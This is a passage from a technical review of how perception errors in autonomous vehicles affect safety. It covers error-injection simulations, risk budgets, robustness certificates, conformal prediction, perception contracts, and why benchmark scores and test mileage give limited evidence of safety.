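Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested directly how perception errors affect driving. In their simulation, a car has to cross a one-way street without traffic lights, through a stream of five cars that have right of way and travel at up to 54 km/h. The control program predicts when the junction will be free and adjusts the car's speed to arrive then. The researchers inserted errors between perception and control, so the results don't depend on which sensor or network would have caused the errors. They simulated 8,695 normal crossings and 9,661 with errors.

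The table compares the odds of a collision (crossings with a collision divided by those without) with the odds in normal runs. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Error | What the program did | Collision odds, relative to normal |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | Deleted one crossing car | 5.2 (3.9–6.9) |
| Blind region | Deleted all cars in a sector 40° to 60° wide | 4.9 (3.7–6.5) |
| Angular drift | Rotated all positions by 5° to 25° | 2.5 (1.9–3.3) |
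| Phantom | Added a car that wasn't there | 2.2 (1.5–3.2) |
| Delay | Delivered data 0.29 or 0.58 seconds late | 1.8 (1.1–2.8) |
| Distance error | Scaled all distances by a random factor | 1.5 (0.7–2.7) |

Losing a car altogether was the most dangerous error on average, but the effects of other errors varied widely with their direction or size. A 25° rotation to the right raised the odds of a collision sevenfold, while rotations to the left had no significant effect, because of the direction the traffic came from. A delay of 0.29 seconds made no significant difference, but one of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. A guarantee for this junction could therefore allow a short delay but would need a tight limit on rotation to the right.

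The experiment also supports the argument about runs of misses. The program decided whether to insert the error in every cycle of about 15 milliseconds in "intermittent" runs, but only once, at the start, in "permanent" runs. Both groups used the same probabilities, from 1% to 50%, so the error was present about 18% of the time in each. Intermittent errors raised the odds of a collision by a factor of 2.3, and permanent ones by 3.9. Most "permanent" runs never had the error, so its effect in the runs that did must have been much larger than this factor suggests. The published figures imply that roughly one in five crossings with a permanent error ended in a collision, compared with about 1.3% of normal crossings.

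Error probabilities of 1% and 5% didn't significantly change the odds of a collision, but 50% raised them 8.5-fold. I doubt another result Nascimento and colleagues report, that errors brought the car 1.6 metres closer to other vehicles on average. The 1% runs contained few errors or none, yet the distance shrank by 1.62 metres in them, compared with 1.52 metres at 25%. Something else probably differed between the two sets of runs.

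The researchers acknowledge that the exact factors apply only to this junction and this simple control program. The ranking may change elsewhere, especially for phantoms. The simulation had no vehicle behind the car, so phantom braking could not cause a rear-end collision, which is the typical accident.

### Dividing a risk target among functions

The usual starting point for setting a permitted error rate, such as one in 10,000, is a target for the whole vehicle. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours. They assume that society will accept self-driving cars only if they are a thousand times safer, which means 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per hour. Demonstrating this by driving would take on the order of a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, and the test would have to start again after every change to the planning software.

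They reserve none of this risk for the planner, because they argue that their driving rules provably never cause an accident if the description of the road is correct. The remaining causes are hardware failures, software bugs and sensing mistakes. They allocate the full 10⁻⁹ to sensing, which strictly speaking leaves nothing for the other two.

The sensing risk then divides between safety-critical misses and ghosts, and among three subsystems that vote. The system makes a mistake only if at least two of the three make it. If each subsystem makes each kind of mistake with a probability of at most p per hour, then

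P(miss or ghost) ≤ 3cp² + 3cp² = 6cp²

where c is 1 if the subsystems fail independently and higher if they tend to fail together. With c = 1, the target of 10⁻⁹ allows p ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, or one mistake in about 77,000 hours. Engineers could check that with data on the order of 100,000 hours for each subsystem. If sensing received only half of the risk, the limit would tighten to one mistake in 110,000 hours.

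All of this depends on c. A correlation of just 0.01 between the subsystems' mistakes would make c almost 800 and raise the risk to about 8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, close to that of human drivers. Dense fog makes both cameras and lidars miss objects, although Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that the two sensors rarely make the same mistake because fog makes lidars report objects that aren't there.

Salay and colleagues carry the division further down, to error rates that engineers can test. They quote two sample claims from earlier work, that a vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles and that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them, to show that a step connecting such claims is missing. Their template supplies that step by multiplying, for each hazardous pattern, how often the scenario occurs, how often the pattern occurs in it, and how often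 a crash follows.

In an invented example, a car has to brake for a stopped vehicle once in 100 hours, and crashes of this type are allowed at most once in 100 million hours. If every hazardous run of misses leads to a crash, such runs may occur in at most one encounter in a million. Engineers can split this allowance among conditions. If 1% of encounters happen in fog, they might permit 50 such runs per million encounters in fog and 0.5 per million in clear air. The template assumes that the rest of the vehicle works as designed, so camera failures need a separate entry.

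The safety benefit of better perception also depends on how much of the risk comes from the planner. In one set of simulations in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), the driving policy's failure rate dominated the accident risk. Perception failures were rare in that model, so most accidents happened when the car had detected the hazard correctly and on time but responded badly.

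### Human sight as the standard

Risk budgets set error rates, but they don't specify how much fog or noise a system must handle. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) use human sight as the standard in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*. If a change to an image doesn't affect people's answers, it shouldn't affect the software's either. They set two requirements for the range of changes that people tolerate: the software's accuracy must not drop, and its answers must stay as consistent as they are under minimal changes. The second requirement can be checked without labelled images.

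To find the tolerated range, they first measured how much a corruption alters an image to the human eye:

Δ = 1 − VIF

VIF (visual information fidelity) is an established measure of how much information from the original image remains. The change Δ is 0 if people can't notice it or if it improves the image, and approaches 1 as the image becomes unrecognisable. About 2,000 participants saw images for 200 milliseconds each and decided whether each one contained a car. Eight corruptions, including blur, frost, noise and changes in brightness, covered the full range of Δ. The threshold for each corruption is where people's accuracy drops significantly.

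People tolerated severe corruption of ImageNet photographs, with their accuracy holding up to Δ = 0.84 for frost, 0.91 for noise and 0.98 for blur. The widely used ImageNet-C benchmark stops short of these three limits but exceeds the human limit for brightness. Engineers can use the human limits to justify a maximum severity, a justification most corruption benchmarks lack.

Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence, but a classifier could fail without losing much accuracy. ResNet50, a standard network, fell only from 99.53% to 99.08% under noise. The test assigned so much uncertainty to this difference that, to pass, the network would have had to score about a percentage point higher on noisy images than on clean ones, which would have been above 100%. The uncertainty came from the spread between batches of 50 images, so testing more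 batches would not have reduced it.

The researchers acknowledge several limitations. Participants only distinguished cars from other things, and the tests weighted every severity setting equally, although heavy snow matters less in the tropics. The thresholds also don't transfer between datasets. The frost threshold was 0.84 for ImageNet photographs but 0.61 for the small, blurry pictures in another dataset, so a company would have to repeat the experiment with images from its own cameras.

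Human sight is also an uncertain standard for safety. A test based on 200-millisecond glimpses underestimates what a driver can see by watching the road for several seconds. Yet matching people may not be safe enough, a point on which Waymo and Tesla also disagree. Because the participants looked at photographs, the requirement covers the software but not details that the camera failed to record. Where people can no longer recognise the car in the photograph, the requirement sets no standard for the software, so the autonomous vehicle still needs a rule for slowing down or stopping.

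## What can be proved mathematically about perception under degraded input?

Researchers can prove three kinds of statement about perception. A robustness certificate proves that a network's output stays the same for every input change in a defined set. Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to calculate an error margin that holds with a chosen probability. A perception contract is derived from the controller and specifies how large perception errors can be before the car becomes unsafe. The theorems are sound, but their assumptions may not hold for a car in fog, and the methods may not handle networks large enough for driving.

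### Checking a network layer by layer

The most direct proof of robustness comes from a program that analyses the network itself. Suppose each pixel of a traffic-sign image may become lighter or darker by up to one grey level on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The program calculates lower and upper limits on the value of each unit in the first layer, uses them to calculate the limits for the second layer, and continues to the output. If the lower limit on the score for "stop sign" is above the upper limit for every other class, no permitted change can alter the answer. The limits get looser with each layer, so the program often has to split the problem into many smaller cases.

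Research groups compare such programs in a yearly competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list the latest tasks, which include:

- VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, with changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values
- traffic-sign classifiers with 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters, nearly all of them restricted to +1 or −1, for images 30 to 64 pixels wide
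- vision transformers, a type of network common in recent image models, cut down to two or three layers and right on only about 60% of clean images
- a simplified version of the object detector YOLO

Of the tasks in VNN-COMP 2025, a competition for programs that verify neural networks, the YOLO object-detection task is the closest to driving. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that the task's detector has a much smaller core than the original and processes images of 52 by 52 pixels. A camera image of 800 by 503 pixels has about 150 times as many input values. A property counts as proved if, after any permitted change to the image, at least one box still identifies the same object with enough confidence. Such a proof doesn't rule out detections of objects that aren't there. A task's inclusion in the competition also doesn't mean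 that any program proved every property in it.

A proof may also not exactly describe the software in the car. Many verification programs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Ladner and colleagues had to standardize the software version and hardware used to check counterexamples, because small rounding differences can make a borderline counterexample invalid.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing doesn't analyse the layers, so it works with networks of any size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the standard version. They wanted protection against deliberate attacks, but the proof covers every change of a given size, whatever its cause. The procedure for an image x is:

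1. Make many copies of x and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy.
2. Run the classifier on all copies. The answer of the "smoothed" classifier is the most frequent class.
3. From the counts, calculate a lower limit p for the probability of that class.
4. If p is above one half, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every change to x that is smaller than

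R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared values. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

Of all the classifiers that would produce the observed p, the worst one divides the space of images with a flat boundary perpendicular to the change. After a change of size s, even this classifier still returns the original class with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ), which is above one half as long as s is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from p alone.

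The certified radius R is small compared with real disturbances. If the classifier is right on 99% of noisy copies of an image (p = 0.99), with noise of σ = 0.25, or 64 grey levels, R is about 0.58 on a scale where each value runs from 0 to 1. A colour image of 800 by 503 pixels has 1,207,200 values, so shifting them all by b gives a disturbance of size b × √1,207,200, or about 1,099b. The certificate therefore covers a uniform brightness shift of 0.58/1,099 ≈ 0.00053, which is about 0.13 of one grey level in 255.

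A single faulty pixel can also change the image by more than the radius. If it drops from mid-grey to black, its three colour values each change by 0.5, which is a Euclidean distance of 0.87.

Taking more samples increases the certified radius only slightly. Certifying a radius of 4σ with 99.9% confidence takes on the order of 100,000 noisy copies, even if they all get the same answer. A haze that brightened the whole image by 20 grey levels would require a radius of 86, and so noise with a standard deviation more than 20 times the full brightness range. Cohen and colleagues point out that higher-resolution images tolerate stronger noise, because neighbouring pixels partly average it out. But the size of a uniform shift grows with resolution at about the same rate, so the guarantee in grey levels hardly improves.

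The tests used ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs. At a radius of 0.5, the smoothed classifier was correct and certified on 49% of images, and its accuracy on clean images was 67%. At a radius of 3, it was correct and certified on 12%, and its clean accuracy was 44%. Each certificate took 110 seconds. With 100 noisy copies, a prediction without a certificate took 0.15 seconds, longer than the 0.1 seconds between frames in many driving datasets, and the classifier returned no prediction for 12% of images.

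### Certificates for brightness, blur and rotation

A brightness shift changes every pixel but can be described by one number. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) therefore adds random noise to that number instead of to the pixels. The classifier processes many copies of the image, each lighter or darker by a random amount, and returns the most frequent class. The same formula for R then applies to the brightness shift. With σ = 0.2 and p = 0.98, for example, R is a shift of 0.41, or about 105 grey levels.

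This works directly when applying a change twice amounts to applying it once with another setting, as with brightness, contrast, Gaussian blur and sideways shifts. Rotation and scaling don't quite have this property, because the program has to interpolate between pixels each time. For those, the method checks many closely spaced angles or sizes and calculates how much the image can change between them.

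The table shows results on 500 ImageNet photographs. The undefended network correctly classified 74.4% of the unaltered photographs. For each change, the table gives this network's accuracy at the worst settings the researchers' search found, so its true worst-case accuracy may be lower.

| Permitted change | Correct and certified | Undefended network, worst settings found |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness, ±40% | 70.0% | 18.4% |
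| Contrast and brightness, both ±40% | 61.4% | 0.0% |
| Gaussian blur, squared radius up to 36 | 51.6% | 8.2% |
| Sideways shift, up to 100 pixels | 50.0% | 46.2% |
| Rotation, ±30° | 30.4% | 37.0% |
| Scaling, ±30% | 26.4% | 49.8% |

The brightness result is strong, but the proof assumes pixel values can exceed the maximum. A real sensor clips them at that maximum, so the certificate doesn't cover saturation by a low sun. The certified share was also much lower when changes were combined, at 32.8% for milder blur, shifts, contrast and brightness together.

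Li and colleagues have only test results for fog and snow. On ImageNet-C at the highest severity, their network scored 21.9%, compared with 18.3% for the undefended network and 25.7% for one trained with a method called AugMix. The standard fog formula shares the property that makes brightness changes easy to handle, because fog of density β₁ followed by fog of density β₂ gives the same image as fog of density β₁ + β₂. The method could therefore in principle cover simulated fog. But the car would need to know the distance at every pixel to add the random extra fog, and the proof would hold only for uniform fog of constant brightness.

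A certificate for a new image also proves only that the answer is stable. Checking whether the answer is right requires a label, so the percentages in the table come from labelled test images.

### Certificates for a camera and lidar together

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *COMMIT*, extended smoothing to detectors that combine a camera and a lidar. Their certificates cover rotations of the car ahead by up to 30° either way, or distances to it between 10 and 15 metres. The certificates are meant to prove that the detector always reports the car with a confidence of at least 0.8, and that its box always overlaps the true one by at least 50%.

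The method adds noise of different strengths to the image and the point cloud and uses the median output, for example the median confidence. It divides the range of angles or distances into small steps. If the image changes by at most M₁ within a step and the point cloud by at most M₂, the shift in the smoothed output depends on

√(M₁²/σ₁² + M₂²/σ₂²)

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the two noise levels. The median can't fall below a certain lower percentile of the outputs measured at the grid points, and the larger this expression, the lower that percentile.

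Before any change, all four detectors in the experiment found every car and placed its box correctly. The table shows the share of scenarios with a certificate over the full range.

| Detector | Sensors | Rotation: car detected | Rotation: box accurate | Distance: car detected | Distance: box accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 75.8% | 0% | 27.4% | 0% |
| SECOND | Lidar | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
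| CLOCs | Both | 50.0% | 53.2% | 61.3% | 48.4% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CLOCs is the only detector with a nonzero result in every column. FocalsConv, which also uses both sensors, has a perfect detection certificate under rotation but none for box accuracy. A zero can also mean the bound is too loose. In the distance test, SECOND's boxes were still accurate in 80.65% of scenarios at the worst distance the researchers found, although none had a certificate.

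Each rotation certificate took 600,000 noisy inputs, with camera images of only 64 by 87 pixels. All 124 scenarios, 62 for each type of change, came from the CARLA simulator. The certificates hold with 95% confidence and assume a limit on how images change within each small step. Huang and colleagues checked this assumption by experiment but didn't prove it. The certificates cover a car turning or braking, which is ordinary traffic rather than a sensor fault. A certificate for rain on the lens or a failing laser would need an equally exact description of how that fault changes both sensors' data.

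### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction needs no description of the disturbance. It treats the network as a black box and learns the size of its errors from labelled examples. For a detector that estimates the distance to the car ahead, the calibration works as follows:

1. Collect n labelled examples that the network has not trained on.
2. Calculate the error of the estimate for each example, and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
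3. Choose an error level α, such as 5%, and take the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For each new image, report the estimate plus or minus q.

The coverage statement is then

P(true distance lies within ±q of the estimate) ≥ 1 − α

With 999 examples and α = 5%, q is the 950th smallest error. If q is 1.8 metres, a prediction of 40 metres becomes the interval 40 ± 1.8 metres, and intervals built this way contain the true value at least 95% of the time. This holds if the new example is like the old ones, because its error is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking and so has at least a 95% chance of being among the first 950.

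The statement requires the examples to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Like any probability bound over a mix of driving conditions, it's an average, so coverage can be much worse at night than by day.

Very low error levels need very large calibration sets. Position (n + 1)(1 − α) must not exceed n, which means

n ≥ 1/α − 1

For an error level of one in a million, n must be at least 999,999. With fewer examples, the required position lies beyond the largest observed error, and the only valid interval is infinitely wide. With exactly 999,999, q is the largest error, so a single wrong label could determine it. A camera that takes ten frames per second records a million in 28 hours, but these frames don't help much because neighbouring ones show nearly the same scene and aren't exchangeable with frames from a later drive.

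A margin around a detected object also does nothing for an object that the detector missed. A variant called conformal risk control addresses this by adjusting the confidence a box needs before the detector reports it. It chooses the highest threshold τ for which

n/(n + 1) · R(τ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

where R(τ) is the average share of objects missed in the calibration images. The expected share missed in a new image is then at most α. Even if the detector misses nothing during calibration, the term 1/(n + 1) again requires 999,999 images for α = one in a million.

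### What happens when the weather changes

If engineers calibrate in clear weather and the car drives into fog, the new examples no longer resemble the calibration examples, so the coverage guarantee doesn't apply. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) measured how much this matters for YOLOv8x, a full-sized object detector that they left unchanged and allowed to miss 20% of objects on average.

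In DAWN, a set of real traffic photographs in fog, rain, snow and sand, a single threshold for all conditions missed 25.1% of objects in fog. Using a separate threshold for each condition lowered the miss rate to between 18.8% and 19.4% in every condition, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. In the larger BDD100K dataset, a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Calibrating on night images brought the miss rate back within the 20% limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, too many for a car to brake for each one.

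Missing one object in five is far from a safety target, and calibration can't lower the miss rate much with this detector. Between 11% and 18% of objects never appeared among its candidate boxes, even at a confidence threshold of 0.001, so no threshold can recover them. The calibration set, half of DAWN's 256 fog images, is also too small to support an error level below 1 in 129.

Separate thresholds also require the car to know the current weather. The camera-only weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried couldn't isolate fog. Their proposed alternative estimates the probability that each box is a real object and keeps the box if

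probability ≥ 1/(1 + λ)

where λ is the number of false alarms that the user accepts to avoid one miss. It needs no weather label, but the researchers have only planned the step that would give it a guarantee. The probabilities themselves shift in bad weather. Among boxes with an estimated probability of about 9% in DAWN's fog images, 17% were real.

Weighted conformal prediction tries to correct for the change without a separate calibration. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) gives the weight of a calibration example x as

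w(x) = dP_test(x) / dP(x)

or how much more common such an example is in the new conditions than in the calibration data. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 calibration images show fog, and the car now spends half of its time in fog. Each fog image gets a weight of 50 and each clear one a weight of about 0.5. The result is valid, but the 100 fog images carry half of the total weight, so the set is worth only about as much as 400 equally weighted images. If the calibration data contain no fog, no weight can make up for it.

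The method also assumes that the relationship between an image and what is actually in the scene stays the same. This is doubtful in dense fog, where an empty road and a road with a stopped car can produce the same grey image. The probability that such an image hides a car then depends on the traffic, which may differ from traffic during the calibration drives. The weights must also be correct, but engineers usually have to estimate them.

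For conditions that change gradually, another version gives recent examples more weight. It suits predictions that the car can soon check, such as where a pedestrian will be in two seconds. It is harder to use for detection because nobody labels the missed objects during the drive.

Robust conformal prediction widens the error margin so that its guarantee holds for every distribution within a chosen distance of the calibration data. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses it to plan safe movements among other agents whose behaviour has changed. The method generates data for the new environment with a diffusion model and uses the wider margin to allow for the model's inaccuracy. In simulation, the planned movements stayed safe under several kinds of change. To apply the guarantee to a camera in fog, engineers would still have to show that the real distribution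 lies within the chosen distance.

### Perception contracts

Conformal prediction gives an error margin without considering whether the car can cope with it. A perception contract starts with that question. Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign developed the idea. It involves a set R of safe states that the car must never leave, and a contract M, which gives for each true state x the set M(x) of perception outputs that may occur. M has to meet two conditions:

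- Conformance: in every state in R and every environment considered, the actual perception output lies in M(x).
- Correctness: whichever output in M(x) the controller receives, its response keeps the car in R.

If both hold and the car starts in R, it stays there, because each step leads to another state in R.

In an invented example, a car has 0.8 metres of space on each side within its lane, so R contains all offsets d from the centre of up to 0.8 metres. At each step, the controller removes half of the offset that it perceives. If perception is wrong by e, the next offset is

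d − (d + e)/2 = (d − e)/2

This stays within 0.8 metres if the error is at most 1.6 − |d|, where d is the car's offset from the middle of the lane in metres. The error can therefore be up to 1.6 metres when the car is in the middle of the lane, but only 0.8 metres at the edge.

*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) describes an early application to lane keeping, using a simulated Polaris GEM e2, a small electric vehicle that finds its lane with a network called LaneNet. The researchers constructed M from recorded data and safety requirements, and proved correctness by analysing the control program, but they could only test conformance to M on samples. Hsieh, Li and colleagues expect fully formal verification of perception models to remain difficult for the foreseeable future (*Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate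 Abstractions*).

Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, later automated the construction of contracts and applied the method to the vehicle's lane tracking and to a farm robot that follows crop rows. They report that the contracts also generalized well to new test images.

Contracts can also help define an operational design domain. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) searched for the conditions in which an aircraft can land safely by camera and a drone can fly through a series of gates, and identified a low sun as a possible danger. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) searched for the range of lighting and other conditions in which a vision-based system reliably converges on its intended path.

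### Correcting perception during the drive

A contract is hard to use on board because M(x) depends on the true state, which the car doesn't know. Working backwards from what the car perceives to the possible true states is more useful. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2024) do this in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* by calculating a set that contains the true value with high probability.

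In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) use such sets to correct a car's perception while it drives. Suppose the camera system estimates that the car ahead is 30 metres away, and in similar conditions it has given this estimate at true distances of 22 to 33 metres. The program passes the riskiest distance, 22 metres, to the controller. They prove that the car stays safe if the true state always lies in the calculated set and any response that is safe in the riskiest state is also safe in the other states in the set.

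The experiment ran adaptive cruise control and lane keeping in the CARLA simulator. YOLOv8n, a small version of YOLO, detected the car ahead, LaneNet detected the lane, and a depth camera measured distances. A small network learned the sets of possible states from 5,000 observations, collected over three hours of driving in 20 weather conditions. The researchers then tested 54 scenarios, combining three roads, six weather settings and three steering methods.

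With perfect perception, all 54 runs were safe. With the camera system, only the nine runs in clear weather were safe, and all 45 in rain and fog ended with a collision or with the car outside the lane. The correction made 33 of these 45 runs (73%) safe. It lengthened driving times by 2.8% on average, so it didn't make the runs safe by stopping the car.

The result depended strongly on the steering method:

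| Steering method | Unsafe runs without correction | Safe after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit | 15 | 6 |
| Stanley | 15 | 12 |
| Simplified kinematic | 15 | 15 |

In all 12 remaining failures, the true state lay outside the calculated set at some point, so the theorem didn't apply. On new test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. At ten observations per second, the other 8.8% would average almost one violation per second. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that any method that learns the sets from data has this problem.

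The theorem's other condition is also demanding. It is natural for following distance, because braking hard enough for a car 22 metres ahead is also enough for one 33 metres ahead. It can fail for lane position, because a car near the left edge and a car near the right edge are equally at risk but have to steer in opposite directions. If fog leaves both positions possible, no choice of "riskiest state" gives a response that is safe in both.

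### Guarantees for the whole control loop

Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, tried to prove the error bound as well, at least near the training data. They treat the perception network as a noisy sensor in a car whose movements follow known linear equations:

next state = A · (current state) + B · (control input) + H · (disturbance)

They assume that the perception error changes smoothly with the car's position. If the error at a training point is e₀ and it changes by at most S per metre, the error at a distance r from that point is at most

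e₀ + S · r

With e₀ = 0.1 metres and S = 0.2, for example, the error within 1 metre of the training point is at most 0.3 metres. The bound is useful only if the car stays that close, so Dean and colleagues design a controller that keeps the car near positions it visited in training as long as the error is within the bound. Staying near those positions in turn keeps the error within the bound.

To estimate S, engineers have to sample the area around each training point densely and add a safety margin that depends on an assumption about smoothness. Spacing the samples one tenth of the radius apart requires about 10ᵈ of them, where d is the number of values that describe the state, so two values require about 100 samples and four require about 10,000.

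The main analysis also assumes that the car's state completely determines the camera image. Fog breaks this assumption because it changes the image the camera records from the same position. The paper allows for random disturbances, such as pixel noise and small obstructions, if the network's response to them is bounded. This allowance covers dense fog only if someone can establish such a bound for it.

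Compared with this approach, the methods from Mitra's group can handle more realistic vehicle dynamics and existing networks whose errors don't change smoothly, but they have to rely on samples to assess conformance. The two lines of work overlap in *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (2022), a paper from Mitra's group that uses a "robust barrier function" from later work by Dean and colleagues. This function keeps a car away from unsafe states even when the car's exact state is unknown.

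More recent methods plan the route and design the controller together. *VISION-SLS* (2026) reports that 100% of runs were safe in a driving test for a one-tenth-scale car, compared with 93% for an earlier method. The task used only three numbers for the car's position and direction and 64 lidar values per observation, whereas a full-sized lidar scan contains tens of thousands of points. The guarantee again holds only if the estimated limit on perception error is valid.

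*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) builds a model of perception errors from sample runs, proves a safety result for the model, and then tests offline whether the result still holds in the environment where the system will operate. This test can show that the result no longer holds in fog or with a new camera. It requires new data from that environment with known true positions, so engineers have to collect data in fog before they can rely on the guarantee there.

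## Why does a good robustness score not show that a vehicle is safe?

Formal guarantees for perception depend on measured errors, and most public measurements come from robustness benchmarks. The best detector on nuScenes-C keeps 93% of its clean score across 27 corruptions. To conclude that a car with this detector is safe in bad weather, an engineer has to make four assumptions: that the benchmark weights conditions by how often cars meet them, that it contains enough independent cases to reveal rare failures, that its score counts the errors that cause crashes, and that the car will drive as its offline results suggest. The road tests in Munich gave reason to doubt the last assumption, and the other three also have problems.

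### How often each condition occurs

Suppose that detector A misses 1% of objects in clear weather, 5% in rain and 40% in dense fog. A benchmark that weights the three conditions equally reports an average miss rate of 15.3%. If a car encounters 90% of objects in clear weather, 9% in rain and 1% in dense fog, the miss rate on the road is

0.90 × 1% + 0.09 × 5% + 0.01 × 40% = 1.75%

The plain average is almost nine times too high. But fog, which accounts for 1% of encounters, contributes 0.4 percentage points of the 1.75% miss rate, or nearly a quarter of all misses.

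The weights can also change which detector is better. Detector B is worse than A in clear weather but better in fog:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate in clear weather, rain and fog | 1%, 5%, 40% | 2%, 5%, 20% |
| Plain average | 15.3% | 9.0% |
| Weighted, 1% of encounters in fog | 1.75% | 2.45% |
| Weighted, 5% in fog and 86% in clear weather | 3.31% | 3.17% |

B scores much higher on the benchmark, but it would miss 40% more objects than A in the first city. B is slightly better in the foggier city. If a company keeps its cars out of dense fog, A is the better choice in both cities.

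The weight given to each condition has to come from data outside the benchmark. Salay and colleagues suggest weather records for rain and visibility, and vehicle sales statistics for the colours and shapes of cars. They also warn that conditions may be linked to the driving situation. For example, roads are more often slippery in heavy rain, so misses in rain tend to occur when the car also needs a longer distance to stop. A weighted miss rate does not account for that longer distance.

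### What a run without failures proves

Dangerous failures are rare, so a test may contain none even if the system is unsafe. Suppose that failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of getting through T hours without one is

P(no failure) = exp(−λT)

Setting this to 5% gives

λ = −ln 0.05 / T ≈ 3/T

After T hours without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 3/T per hour, because at any higher rate more than 95% of such tests would have produced at least one failure. One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/T, and two raise it to about 6.3/T.

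The validation set of nuScenes contains 150 scenes of 20 seconds each, or 50 minutes of driving. A system that made no dangerous errors in that time would have shown only that such errors happen fewer than about 3.6 times an hour. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours.

Corrupting a dataset does not add new traffic situations. nuScenes-C applies 27 corruptions at five severity levels, which turns 50 minutes of driving into 112 hours, but all 135 copies show the same traffic. A child runs into the road in the copies only if one does in the original recording.

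### Why more video frames add little

Counting frames instead of hours makes a test look much larger. The 150 scenes contain about 6,000 labelled moments, two per second. If these moments were independent, a detector that missed the car ahead in none of them would have a miss rate of at most 0.05%, by the same formula.

But the 40 moments in a scene show mostly the same cars, in the same light, through the same lens. The risk analysis in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (2023) assumes independence over time, but the paper acknowledges that this assumption would not hold in a practical system. Weather and light hardly change between consecutive samples, and the car's earlier actions affect what it records next.

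Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of frames, m the number per scene and ρ the correlation between errors within a scene. With n = 6,000, m = 40 and ρ = 0.5, the frames are worth about 290 independent ones, and the limit on the miss rate rises from 0.05% to about 1%. If errors within a scene always occur together, only the 150 scenes count. Recording at 20 frames per second instead of two would hardly change either figure.

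### How many miles would be enough?

Kalra and Paddock of RAND applied this reasoning to whole vehicles in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the death rate itself to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet. They concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale.

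Google's fleet had driven 1.3 million autonomous miles by then. Its successor, Waymo, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the first calculation. If those miles had involved no deaths, they would show that Waymo's death rate is probably no higher than the human average in 2013. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

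Less severe crashes are more frequent, so they provide stronger evidence. Waymo's figures imply that its cars had three crashes with a serious injury or death, whereas average human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance in the same areas. The expected number for Waymo could be as high as 7.8, with only three happening by chance, but that would still be 87% below the human figure. The company also reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury. It adjusts the human figures for where in each city its cars drive, and anyone can check the crashes against the reports it must file with the US safety regulator.

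This is far better evidence of safety than any benchmark score, but it applies to the service as a whole, in the places and at the times it operates. Analysts caution that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The total is also weak evidence about safety in particular weather. If 1% of the miles had been in dense fog with no serious crashes, the serious-crash rate in fog could still be as high as about 1.1 per million miles, five times the human benchmark for all conditions.

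Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes nothing is known about the car except its mileage. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a mailing list on system safety objects that nobody would develop a vehicle without taking precautions that justify some confidence in it before it drives. The contributor and colleagues instead calculate how much the driving adds to that confidence.

As a simplified example, suppose a car causes a death either once in 10 million miles or once in a billion, and has driven 30 million miles without one. If engineers initially considered the two rates equally likely, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 5%. If earlier evidence had already reduced that probability to 10%, it falls to 0.6%. Good laboratory tests can therefore make road miles more useful as evidence. But the result depends heavily on the starting probability, which is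 hard to justify, and the contributor accepts that strong claims remain difficult to prove.

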